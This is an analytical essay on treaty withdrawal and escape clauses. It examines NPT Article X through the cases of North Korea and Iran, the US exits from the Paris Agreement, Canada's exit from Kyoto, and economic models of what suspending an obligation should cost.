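Other delegations tried to change the grounds for withdrawal. Egypt argued in 1966 that leaving should depend on a violation, or on somebody supplying nuclear weapons to another state, rather than be a matter of "absolute discretionary power". Nigeria wanted to let a state leave if the treaty's aims were being frustrated, or if another country's refusal to join threatened the balance of power in its region. Neither succeeded. The treaty's vague wording suited governments that had different events in mind. Italy and West Germany worried about what would happen if NATO dissolved, and US Secretary of State Dean Rusk named that as a possible ground, along with the outbreak of war.

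In nearly all these scenarios, a state left because another state had broken the treaty or stayed outside it. The negotiators seem to have given little thought to a party that broke the treaty and then left.

### North Korea, 1993 to 2006

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of nuclear research assistance. It then delayed its inspection agreement for more than five years, according to *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003). Inspectors soon concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two more sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was withdrawing.

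North Korea gave two reasons for withdrawing: Team Spirit, a joint exercise by American and South Korean forces, and the inspectors' "lack of impartiality". Bunn and Timerbaev reject both as unrelated to the treaty's subject matter. They point out that the exercise was one of many, and that the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. Their rejection of the second reason seems too strict, since the treaty itself requires inspections. It is harder to see how a request to look at two more sites could have jeopardised North Korea's supreme interests, unless the country had something to hide there.

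The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April. According to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*, most members appeared ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but China refused. On 11 May the Council adopted Resolution 825 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with its inspection agreement, but did not order it to do either.

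North Korea still kept the inspectors out, but it began talks with the United States. On 11 June, one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect, it announced that it was suspending the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. The crisis returned in 1994, and former US president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that June to defuse it. In October the two countries signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The notice period had given diplomats time to make a deal, as the treaty's negotiators had hoped, but North Korea had also learned that giving notice of withdrawal could get the United States to negotiate.

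The framework collapsed in late 2002, after American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day because, by its count, all but one day of the notice period had already run in 1993. In its letter, North Korea complained that President George W. Bush had included it in an "axis of evil" and made it a target for pre-emptive attack. It also said that it had no intention of making nuclear weapons.

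The one-day claim is weak. Article X.1 has no provision for suspending a notice. If it allowed this, a state could give notice once, suspend it on the last day and then leave overnight even decades later, which would defeat the purpose of warning the Council. Du Preez and Potter reported that the general view in 2003 was that the January letter had started a new notice period ending on 10 April. After that date the argument mattered much less in practice, because three months had passed however the period was counted.

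The Council took no action in those months. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council again on 12 February. China and Russia objected to the Council's involvement, and on 8 April China stalled a statement that would have criticised North Korea, saying it would complicate diplomacy. The members met behind closed doors on 9 April, the day before the withdrawal took effect, and their president told reporters afterwards that they had "expressed their concern". The Council was badly divided over the war in Iraq, and North Korea had warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

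In July 2006, after North Korea had tested missiles, the UN Security Council deplored the withdrawal in the preamble to a resolution. It took firmer action only after North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October. Five days later, in Resolution 1718, it imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty. The wording is ambiguous about whether the withdrawal was final, since "retract" suggests that it might not have been and "return" suggests that it was.

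The parties have preserved this ambiguity ever since. Ford recounts in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that North Korea's nameplate has stayed behind the chair's desk at their conferences, so that nobody has to display or discard it. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) gives the number of parties as 191, which appears to include North Korea. But in May 2026 North Korea's UN ambassador, Kim Song, said that it was not bound by the treaty "in any case", as quoted in IANS's *North Korea Declares Itself Not Bound by NPT, Rejects UN Pressure* (2026).

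### Who may judge the reasons

In *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, the law professor Daniel Joyner argues that only the withdrawing state may decide whether its reasons are good enough. He points to the words "decides" and "regards" in the treaty's withdrawal clause and finds nothing in the negotiating history to contradict them. In his view, the only limit is good faith, which rules out withdrawing on a pretext, and other states and the Security Council may criticise the decision but cannot overrule it.

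Joyner also thinks that a defective notice does not undo a withdrawal, relying on the Japanese scholar Masahiko Asada. By analogy, states that use force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council and usually do not, but nobody concludes that they were not defending themselves. On this view, North Korea left the treaty on 10 April 2003 and owes at most some form of reparation for its faulty notice. Others disagree, including Flatoff (2026), who in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* calls the exit illegal because North Korea did not give proper notice.

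Bunn and Rhinelander take the opposite view on the main question. They argue that because Article X requires a withdrawing state to send its reasons to the Security Council, which the test ban treaty did not, the negotiators must have wanted the Council to act on those reasons. In their view, the Council may delay, attach conditions to or prohibit a withdrawal that could threaten peace, and the parties consented to this when they accepted Article X.

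Joyner has the better reading of the text, since the negotiators considered Egypt's proposal for an objective test and did not adopt it. Nielsen and Simpson, who take the added duties seriously, conclude that the Council may review and judge the grounds for withdrawal but cannot veto it. However, the Council does not need Article X in order to act. The UN Charter lets it respond to any threat to the peace, and its binding decisions prevail over rights that states have under other treaties. It could therefore forbid North Korea to build nuclear weapons whether or not North Korea had left the NPT, and it did so in 2006. The main constraint is political, because any of the five permanent members can block a decision.

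A separate dispute concerns states that break the treaty and then withdraw. In 2004 Germany proposed that a party in breach should not be able to use the withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances and several of the Argentine awards support this approach, since they count a state's own conduct against it. But Article X contains no such condition, and a conference that added one would in effect be amending the treaty.

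The duty of good faith may lead to the same result in the worst cases, since a government caught cheating can hardly claim in good faith that the inspections that caught it are an extraordinary event. But the treaty provides no court to rule on that. Holding a state in the treaty against its will would also have limited effect, because inspectors would have a clearer right of access but no better means of getting in.

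There is much less controversy over whether a state remains responsible for violations it committed before it withdrew. It does under the general rule in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, and the Security Council affirmed this for the NPT in Resolution 1887 of September 2009.

### Making exit costlier

Most reformers accept the right to leave and try to reduce what a state gains by leaving. Before the 2005 review conference, the EU's members agreed that nuclear materials and facilities developed for peaceful purposes under the treaty should stay under inspection after a state withdraws. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, later proposed that the Security Council make this binding in advance, through a resolution that applies to every state. He also wanted supplier countries to refuse nuclear exports to any state that had not accepted inspections it could never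 end. This idea has a precedent in an older type of IAEA agreement, which covers particular facilities and does not depend on membership of the NPT.

France proposed in 2004 that a withdrawing state should return the nuclear materials, facilities and technology it had acquired from abroad while it was a party. This would have had little effect on North Korea. Bunn and Rhinelander note that North Korea's plutonium came from a reactor copied from a published British design, and that the uranium fuel probably came largely from its own mines. The proposal would matter more to a country with imported power reactors.

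A third group of proposals would make the Council respond automatically. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the head of the IAEA, wanted every notice of withdrawal to prompt a Council review. A panel of former leaders appointed by the UN Secretary-General wanted each notice to trigger an immediate check on whether the state had kept its promises. In Resolution 1887 the Council undertook to address any notice "without delay", including the events cited in it. It went less far on the other proposals, only encouraging suppliers to seek the return of exported items and urging them to require permanent inspections. No state has given notice since, so the Council has not yet had to act on its undertaking.

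The parties hold a review conference every five years and decide by consensus, which lets a single government block the outcome. The 2005 conference could not agree on any substantive conclusions, so it adopted none of the proposals on withdrawal.

Ford, who ran American non-proliferation policy until January 2021, attributes the resistance to the interests of three groups. Iran wants to keep its exit open, and Saudi Arabia and Turkey may want the same. Russia and China do not much mind proliferation that mainly troubles the United States. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement think that the treaty is unfair because the nuclear powers have not disarmed, and that stricter exit terms would lock everyone else into it. This account of Russian and Chinese motives comes from an official who spent years opposing both governments. China gave a different reason in 2003, saying that pressure would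 spoil the chance of negotiations.

The non-aligned complaint seems stronger than Ford allows. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, partly because Italy and West Germany did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, which left Article X.1 as the only way for a state to limit its commitment. Ford concedes that it is somewhat unfair to change the exit terms after states have signed up to them. He also admits that a democracy abandoned by its allies and facing conquest by a nuclear power might have good grounds to leave, but he thinks no country has yet made a serious case that it is in that position.

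The latest review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, also failed. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four versions of an outcome document. The United States insisted on wording that faulted Iran. Iran refused, and complained that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). This was the first time three conferences in a row had failed, as Elbahtimy notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026). The first of the three failed over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and the second over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. None failed over withdrawal, but new withdrawal rules cannot pass while other disputes continue to block the whole document.

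### Iran's threats

Iran has threatened for years to leave the treaty but has not given notice of withdrawal. The current round of threats began in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear facilities. On 16 June the foreign ministry said parliament was preparing a bill to withdraw (Reuters, *Iran foreign ministry says parliament is preparing bill to leave NPT*, 2025). On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, but a day later its foreign minister said the country remained committed to the treaty (The Irish Times, *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister*, 2025). In September, after UN sanctions returned, a parliamentary commission settled on a draft bill (Ghana News Agency, *Iran takes first steps to exit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2025).

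Israel and the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and a month later a member of parliament introduced another withdrawal bill. It would also need the approval of the Guardian Council, which can veto legislation. In September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that the decision on withdrawal would depend on American behaviour (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). On 1 November he suggested that Iran could leave if hostilities resumed (Sputnik, *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume*, 2026). The foreign ministry said on 23 November that Iran had made no decision (RT, *МИД Ирана*, 2026). Iran was therefore still a party at the start of December 2026, and a notice sent then would not take effect until March 2027.

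If Iran did give notice, it would have a better case than North Korea had. Air attacks on nuclear sites subject to inspection are clearly extraordinary and related to the treaty's subject matter. Even before these attacks, Joyner thought Iran could offer reasons at least as good as those the United States gave for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement on 12 June 2025, the day before the first Israeli strikes, so Iran could not leave under the German proposal.

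Analysts quoted in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) think Iran gains more from threatening to withdraw than it would from withdrawing. Iran has about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade, and inspectors have been unable to verify where much of it is. By staying in the treaty and restricting inspections, Iran keeps other governments unsure whether it intends to build a weapon. A notice of withdrawal would look like a declaration that it does, and would give Israel and the United States three months to act. The notice period does seem to discourage Iran from leaving, but because Iran fears air strikes rather than a debate in the Security Council.

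The treaty has no derogation clause allowing a party to suspend inspections. Iran has suspended them anyway and has set no date for resuming them, only the condition that its facilities be secure.

### Other arms treaties

| Treaty | Who left, and when | Notice | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | United States, June 2002 | Six months | The treaty prevented defences against missiles from terrorists or "rogue states" |
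| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | United States, August 2019 | Six months | Russia had deployed a banned missile |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | United States, November 2020 | Six months | Russian violations |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, December 2025 to February 2026 | Six months | The military threat from Russia |

The first two treaties have withdrawal clauses much like Article X.1, but they give the Security Council no role. President Bush explained the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by describing how the world had changed since 1972, and he cited no specific extraordinary event. Joyner notes that no state, including Russia, disputed the validity of his reasons.

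*Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, by Ahlström, compares North Korea's withdrawal with the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The United States withdrew because its plans would have violated the ABM Treaty, whereas North Korea had already violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it withdrew. The duty to give reasons had no moderating effect in either case, and Ahlström finds neither government's arguments persuasive. The paper goes too far in claiming that neither country suffered any negative consequences. Russia's parliament had made the ABM Treaty a condition of START II, an agreement to cut long-range nuclear weapons, and Russia abandoned START II the day after the American withdrawal took effect.

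The US withdrawal from the INF Treaty came closer to what the negotiators of 1963 intended, because the United States was responding to a Russian violation that its NATO allies agreed had occurred. It gave notice and suspended its obligations in February 2019. Russia denied the violation and suspended its obligations too, and neither side used the six-month notice period to save the treaty.

The Open Skies Treaty, which permits unarmed observation flights, offers some evidence on automatic meetings. Its parties must hold a conference within 60 days of a notice of withdrawal. They met in July 2020, but the United States still left on schedule in November, and Russia followed in December 2021. But that conference could only discuss the effects of the withdrawal, whereas the Security Council could impose penalties for leaving the NPT if its permanent members agreed.

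The Mine Ban Treaty has the most demanding exit clause of the four. A withdrawing party must send its reasons to the Security Council as well as to the other parties, though it doesn't have to show that anything extraordinary has happened. A party at war also remains bound by the treaty until the conflict ends, which led Ukraine to claim a suspension instead of withdrawing.

The five countries that left all border Russia, and all were at peace when they left. The bar on wartime exit was meant to keep the landmine ban in force when armies most want to use mines. It also gives a government that fears an invasion a strong reason to leave early, because it will be too late once the war begins.

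## The Paris Agreement and the two United States exits

The exit clause of the Paris Agreement sets no conditions on why a party may leave, but it restricts when, as does the Mine Ban Treaty's bar on leaving during a war. Only the United States has used the clause, and it has left twice. The clause delayed the first exit by almost a full presidential term and the second by a year.

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015 under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (the climate convention). Their goal is to hold global warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels while trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each party chooses its own emissions target, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years.

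### Article 28

The exit clause, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2015 Paris Agreement* (2015), has three paragraphs. A party may give notice of withdrawal only after the agreement has been in force for that party for three years. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN Secretary-General receives the notice, or later if the party prefers. A party that leaves the climate convention automatically leaves the Paris Agreement too.

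Because of the three-year lock-in and the one-year notice period, a state that stays in the convention must remain in the Paris Agreement for at least four years. Article 28 requires no triggering event, review, compensation or reasons, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a departing state to explain what has jeopardised its "supreme interests". In the 2019 letter quoted by the United Nations (2019), US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo only gave notice of withdrawal and stated when it would take effect. He explained the decision separately, in public, as a response to an "unfair economic burden" on Americans.

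### Four years, then one

| Step | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement enters into force for the US | 4 November 2016 | 19 February 2021 |
| Donald Trump takes office | 20 January 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| Trump announces withdrawal | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| Earliest date for notice | 4 November 2019 | 19 February 2024 |
| US gives notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
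| Exit takes effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| US returns | 19 February 2021 | Still outside in December 2026 |

The first lock-in period began four days before Trump won the 2016 election. In August 2017 his government told the UN, in a letter the UN circulated as *United States of America* (2017), that it would give notice of withdrawal "as soon as it is eligible to do so". It gave notice on the first permitted day, and the exit took effect the day after the 2020 election, which Trump lost to Joe Biden.

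Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, and the agreement took effect for the United States 30 days later. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025) puts the absence at 77 days, which counts only to Biden's signature. The absence lasted 107 days if counted to the legal return.

Rejoining started a new three-year lock-in, because the period runs from the date the agreement enters into force for each party. It ended eleven months before Trump returned to office, so only the notice year remained. A three-year lock-in therefore delays a new president's withdrawal only if the previous president joined late in a term, as Barack Obama did. If a president joins at the start of a four-year term, the lock-in ends before the next president takes office, so it would have to last longer than a term to restrain that successor.

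In 2017, the United States could have left the Paris Agreement faster by withdrawing from the climate convention, which would have taken it out of both treaties on a year's notice. The convention's lock-in period had ended in the 1990s. The first Trump administration chose to stay in the convention, as Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* points out.

The first lock-in kept the United States a party to the agreement for more than three years after Trump announced the withdrawal, but he said when announcing it that the country would immediately stop implementing the agreement.

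In 2025 Trump tried to skip the one-year notice period. His administration's *Executive Order 14162* (2025) stated that the United States would consider its withdrawal "and any attendant obligations" effective as soon as it gave notice. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours leaving, accordingly describes the exit as immediate in *We're out of the Paris Agreement—again!* But a president cannot shorten a treaty's notice period by domestic order, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) gave the effective date as 27 January 2026.

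The disagreement had little practical effect. Knox, Bodansky and Rajamani (2025) write in *The Trump Administration Steps Back from International Environmental Cooperation* that the only procedural duties that fell due before the exit were to submit a national target and a progress report. The Biden administration had already submitted both.

### What a departing state stops owing

A party to the Paris Agreement must submit a target, take domestic measures aimed at meeting it and report every two years. Rich countries must also help finance climate action in poorer ones, though the agreement sets no amount for any individual country. A state that withdraws no longer has any of these obligations under the agreement.

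The Paris Agreement obliges parties to have targets that they intend to achieve, but missing a target is not a breach. A party that withdraws therefore had no duty to hit its target even before it left. A committee can look into a party's failure to submit a target or report, but the agreement requires the committee to be "non-punitive".

A state that withdraws in accordance with Article 28 breaks no rule, so it faces no legal penalty. The other parties have little to withhold in return, since a country that raised its own emissions to punish the United States would also harm itself.

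A state still has some climate duties after it leaves the treaties. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said that customary law obliges every state to prevent serious harm to the climate and to cooperate with others. A state outside the climate treaties that does not cooperate in an equivalent way bears "the full burden of demonstrating" that it complies with these duties. Knox and colleagues think this leaves the United States open to legal claims. Leaving may therefore have weakened its legal position, though the opinion is not binding and a claimant would still have to find a court with jurisdiction.

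### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

Canada had more to gain from leaving the Kyoto Protocol than the United States had from leaving the Paris Agreement. The 1997 protocol, also concluded under the climate convention, set binding targets for industrialised countries. Canada had to keep its average emissions in 2008–2012 to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, and its emissions were far above that target. A country that missed its target would have 1.3 tonnes deducted from its next allowance for every excess tonne, and could lose the right to sell emission permits.

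The Kyoto Protocol's exit clause has the same terms as Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, and Canada had been free to give notice since 2008. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced the withdrawal on 12 December 2011. He estimated that complying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on foreign permits. The UN received the notice on 15 December, so the withdrawal took effect a year later, 16 days before the five-year target period ended. Canada could not be found in breach of its target until that period was over, so it left before any such finding was possible.

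No other country withdrew from Kyoto. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in but declined to take on targets for the next period, which freed them from further cuts without the embarrassment of leaving. Under the Paris Agreement a government has even less need to leave, because it can set itself an easy target.

### Leaving the climate convention

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered American withdrawal from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the climate convention. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), defined withdrawal from UN entities as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law", so it was unclear whether a formal exit would follow. The government resolved this by giving notice on 27 February, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027,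 according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

In December 2026 the United States is still a party to the convention. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it could cancel its notice before the exit takes effect, but the current administration is unlikely to do so.

The United States had largely stopped taking part before it gave notice. In 2025 it sent no delegation to the annual climate summit and did not submit the emissions inventory that the convention requires, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). It also stopped paying its share of the climate secretariat's core budget, usually about 22 per cent. Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists promised to cover the gap. Several experts told Carbon Brief that a formal exit would change little in practice.

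Leaving the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change makes returning to the Paris Agreement slower, because only parties to the convention may join the agreement. A state becomes a party to the convention 90 days after submitting its papers, and to the agreement after another 30. If a president elected in 2028 began on inauguration day, the United States could be back in both by about 20 May 2029. Rejoining the agreement took only 30 days under Biden because the United States was still a party to the convention.

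### Who may leave, and who may return

The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty but does not mention leaving one. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Jimmy Carter's termination of a defence treaty with Taiwan without deciding whether he had the power to end it. A lower court dismissed a similar challenge in 2002, also without deciding the question, after President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

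The mainstream view is that a president may withdraw from a treaty alone if the treaty permits it and neither the Senate nor Congress has set limits. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, proposes a "mirror image" rule instead. Nevitt and Patel (2026) explain in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* that under this rule, leaving a treaty the Senate had approved would require the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. That requirement would apply to the climate convention, which the Senate consented to without opposition in 1992, but not to the Paris Agreement, which Obama joined on presidential authority.

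Koh's rule would make American commitments more reliable, but it does not match past practice. Presidents have repeatedly withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, Congress has seldom resisted, and the courts have avoided ruling on whether presidents may do so.

Experts disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote. Jean Galbraith, a law professor, argues that the Senate's 1992 consent is still valid. Nevitt and Patel agree, noting that the Senate did not limit its consent to one unbroken period of membership. Michael Gerrard, another law professor, told Carbon Brief that no court has tested the theory. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thinks a new vote would be necessary and sees "no way back".

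Galbraith's argument seems stronger, and judges who will not review an exit would probably not review a return either. Congress could still block this route by cancelling the 1992 consent. A president would then need 67 Senate votes if every senator voted, which looks unattainable for a climate treaty at present.

### What other states did

No other country followed the United States out of the agreement. After the first exit, the UN climate secretariat issued a joint statement with Chile, France, Italy and Britain supporting climate action, according to World Nuclear News' *USA formally withdraws from Paris Agreement*. When the second exit took effect, the agreement still had 194 parties, including the EU, according to UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement*. The Council on Foreign Relations lists Iran, Libya and Yemen as the only other countries outside it.

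The exits' effect on other countries' targets is harder to determine. By 2022, 74 per cent of the parties that had submitted new or updated targets had strengthened them, but the United States had rejoined by then. The climate secretariat reported "stagnation" in the combined targets in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The Congressional Research Service counted 17 countries that submitted targets in the eleven weeks after the January 2025 order. Some researchers expected exit to have little effect, because governments base their targets on national interests and do not offer them in exchange for other countries' targets.

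A government can loosen its commitment without leaving the Paris Agreement. *Falta de ambición* (Avramow, 2026) reports that Argentina did so in November 2026, when it submitted, two years late, a target that relaxes its emissions limit.

The UN's annual report on emissions, published in October 2026, projected 2.6°C of warming this century if countries meet their remaining pledges. It attributed the worse outlook since the previous year's report partly to the loss of the American pledge. Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, put the increase at 0.3°C, while Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) put it at 0.1°C, probably because the previous estimate was a range of 2.3 to 2.5°C.

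### Did easy exit buy membership?

Defenders of easy exit can point to the number of parties to the Paris Agreement, which fits Helfer's view of exit clauses as insurance. But the exit clause cannot explain why the United States joined Paris and not the Kyoto Protocol, which had the same exit terms. The United States stayed out of Kyoto mainly because the protocol set no targets for large developing countries such as China and India.

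The Paris Agreement's targets, which each country sets for itself and is not legally bound to meet, better explain how the United States could join and leave. Gerrard says that Obama considered Senate approval unnecessary because the agreement did not impose binding legal obligations on the United States. The weak commitment thus helped bring the country in, but it also made leaving easier, since Trump did not have to undo a Senate vote.

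Critics say a commitment means little if a state can withdraw from it on a year's notice. The American reversals partly support this criticism. Nevitt and Patel argue that other governments can no longer rely on American commitments, and a country planning its own cuts does need to know what the largest emitters will do. Using a trade model, Mario Larch and Joschka Wanner found in a 2024 study cited by the Congressional Research Service that American non-participation would reduce the agreement's global emissions cuts by 38 per cent. But the model assumes that the United States would meet its target if it stayed, which the agreement does not compel it to do.

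A stricter exit clause would probably not have changed much by itself. The United States stopped implementing the agreement in 2017, when it could not yet leave, and it failed to submit its emissions inventory in 2025 while still bound by the convention. Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol suggests that easy exit does more damage when targets are binding, because a government can then avoid its target by leaving. Negotiators could prevent this by making states wait longer before they can withdraw, or by keeping a state liable for any target period it had begun. Some governments would probably refuse to join on those terms, but it is unclear how many, because negotiators have not yet tried them in a global climate treaty.

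## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Every flexibility clause involves the same trade-off that the negotiators of the Paris Agreement faced. If governments can easily suspend their obligations or leave, more of them will join, but each promise is worth less. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argue that an escape clause, which lets a government suspend its obligations for a time, makes an agreement easier to reach and more likely to last, as long as a government that uses it incurs some penalty.

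### What a suspension should cost

The theory builds on the insurance and safety valve arguments for Article XIX. It starts from the premise that a government signing a trade agreement doesn't know how hard its industries will press for protection in five years. An escape clause also makes the initial agreement easier to negotiate, because governments fight hardest over terms that will bind them for decades, and the clause offers relief in bad years.

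Suppose two governments have an agreement. A government gains 2 from suspending it for a year in normal times and 10 in a crisis, and the other government loses 5 either way. Their combined payoff is highest if each suspends only in a crisis, when its gain exceeds the other's loss. But neither can see how much political pressure the other is under, so either could claim a crisis every year. Bagwell and Staiger (2004) model this problem in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* by treating political pressure as private information.

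A charge for suspending solves the problem. If the charge is 5, a government that suspends in a normal year loses 3, so it complies. In a crisis it still gains 5, so it suspends. With any charge between 2 and 10, governments suspend only in real emergencies, and nobody has to investigate whether an emergency is real. The table compares three charges over ten years, assuming each government has two crises in that time.

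| Charge | In a normal year | In a crisis | Each government's net gain over ten years, compared with never suspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suspends | Suspends | −14 |
| 5, paid to the other government | Complies | Suspends | +10 |
| 15 | Complies | Complies or breaks the agreement | 0 if both always comply |

With no charge, each government gains 36 from its own ten suspensions and loses 50 from the other's, so both would be better off without the clause.

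If the charge is 15, the government would not use the clause, and what it does in a crisis depends on how much it values the agreement's future. If it expects future cooperation to be worth 12, it will comply, because breaking the agreement would gain it only 10. If it expects 8, it will break the agreement, and it would not pay a charge of 9 to preserve it either. The charge therefore has to be lower than both the value of the agreement and the value of suspending.

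Rosendorff and Milner find that some currency agreements made escape too easy and others made it too hard. Under the Bretton Woods system, set up after the Second World War, a country could devalue if it faced a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term that even economists could not define precisely. Countries used the clause often, and cooperation suffered. Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism became steadily stricter about devaluation as its members moved towards a common currency, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992.

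It also matters who receives the charge. Compensation goes to the party that the suspension harms, while money spent on legal fees and paperwork goes to neither party. If the charge of 5 consisted entirely of fees and paperwork, the ten-year gain in the example would fall from 10 to nothing. Burdensome procedures can deter false claims, but they should be no more burdensome than deterrence requires.

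A more serious problem is that the same charge affects some governments more strongly than others. Suppose one government feels only a fifth of the charge, perhaps because its economy is too large for others to retaliate against, or because no court or voter will hold it to account, while another feels three times the charge. If the charge is 5, the first government feels 1 and suspends every year, while the second feels 15 and never suspends. No single charge works for both, because deterring the first in normal years takes a charge above 10, but the second stops using the clause even in a crisis once the charge passes about 3.3. Rosendorff and Milner model only identical governments. They expect that in practice a country able to absorb shocks would want a high charge, and one whose government gives in easily to special interests would want a low one.

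An agreement can require proof instead of payment. Helfer describes research by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc on how GATT moved from payment to proof. As compensation and retaliation faded, governments increasingly had to show that they met the conditions for a safeguard measure, and other countries could challenge them. Pelc regards payment and proof as alternative ways of preventing abuse. But review deters a government only if losing has consequences. In the example, an even chance of losing 3 is equivalent to a charge of 1.5, which would not stop a false claim in a normal year.

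### Evidence from many treaties

The theory predicts that governments will use clauses more often when they are less burdensome to invoke, and American trade cases fit this prediction. Rosendorff and Milner report that safeguard petitions under the American escape clause never averaged more than 11 a year, while petitions for anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties reached an average of 92 a year in the early 1980s. Other researchers attribute the gap to the better odds of winning an anti-dumping case. Rosendorff and Milner reply that the odds reflect the burden of using safeguards, because governments reject safeguard petitions to avoid compensating exporters. The petition counts fit either explanation, and safeguards also required proof of more serious injury.

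Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested the claim that flexibility leads governments to promise more. They treated anti-dumping as the trade system's main flexibility clause, which a country can use only if it has its own anti-dumping law. They found that countries with such a law were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. WTO members are also more likely to adopt these laws, so they corrected for reverse causation. Their study is the best direct evidence for the theory among those reviewed here, though it covers only trade.

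Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of UN-registered treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that the average agreement has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause. Safeguards and derogations are therefore unusual, although scholars have studied them most closely. About half of the agreements provide for settling disputes, but the share is under a third for environmental agreements and about twice that for human rights agreements. More than 80 per cent of the economic agreements have an end date, so a government willing to wait has another way out.

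Koremenos argues that governments fit these terms to the problem they are trying to solve. An earlier study by Koremenos and a colleague, summarised by Helfer, found longer notice periods in treaties whose parties are tempted to cheat. It also found that treaties meant to restrict a government's own future choices tended to make it wait longer before it could leave. The Paris Agreement's three-year lock-in fits the second pattern. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not fit the first, because its notice period is only three months even though cheating is the main worry.

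Exits are infrequent but routine. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted one exit from a multilateral treaty for about every 21 ratifications between 1945 and 2004. Of the treaties dating from 1945 to 1949, 14 per cent had lost at least one party. A government that joins a revised labour convention may automatically leave the old one, so not every exit is a sign of trouble. But the count omits threats to leave and notices that governments cancelled before they took effect.

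Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas collected similar data on 534 international organisations and summarise them in Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*. Between 1914 and 2022, countries withdrew 387 times, from 90 organisations. The rate did not rise in the last 10 to 15 years of that period, and populist leaders were no more likely than others to take their countries out. About two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate a change, and half of the countries that withdrew later came back. Many governments may therefore be using withdrawal as a temporary suspension, which would make sense if most agreements offer no other way to suspend participation.

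Forbidding exit does not seem to prevent it. In the 1950s the Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization, whose constitution had no exit clause, and three Eastern European countries left the UN's cultural organisation, UNESCO. According to Helfer, they all returned within a few years and accepted the official view that they had been inactive but had never left. Some paid part of their missed dues. UNESCO's members then amended its constitution to permit withdrawal.

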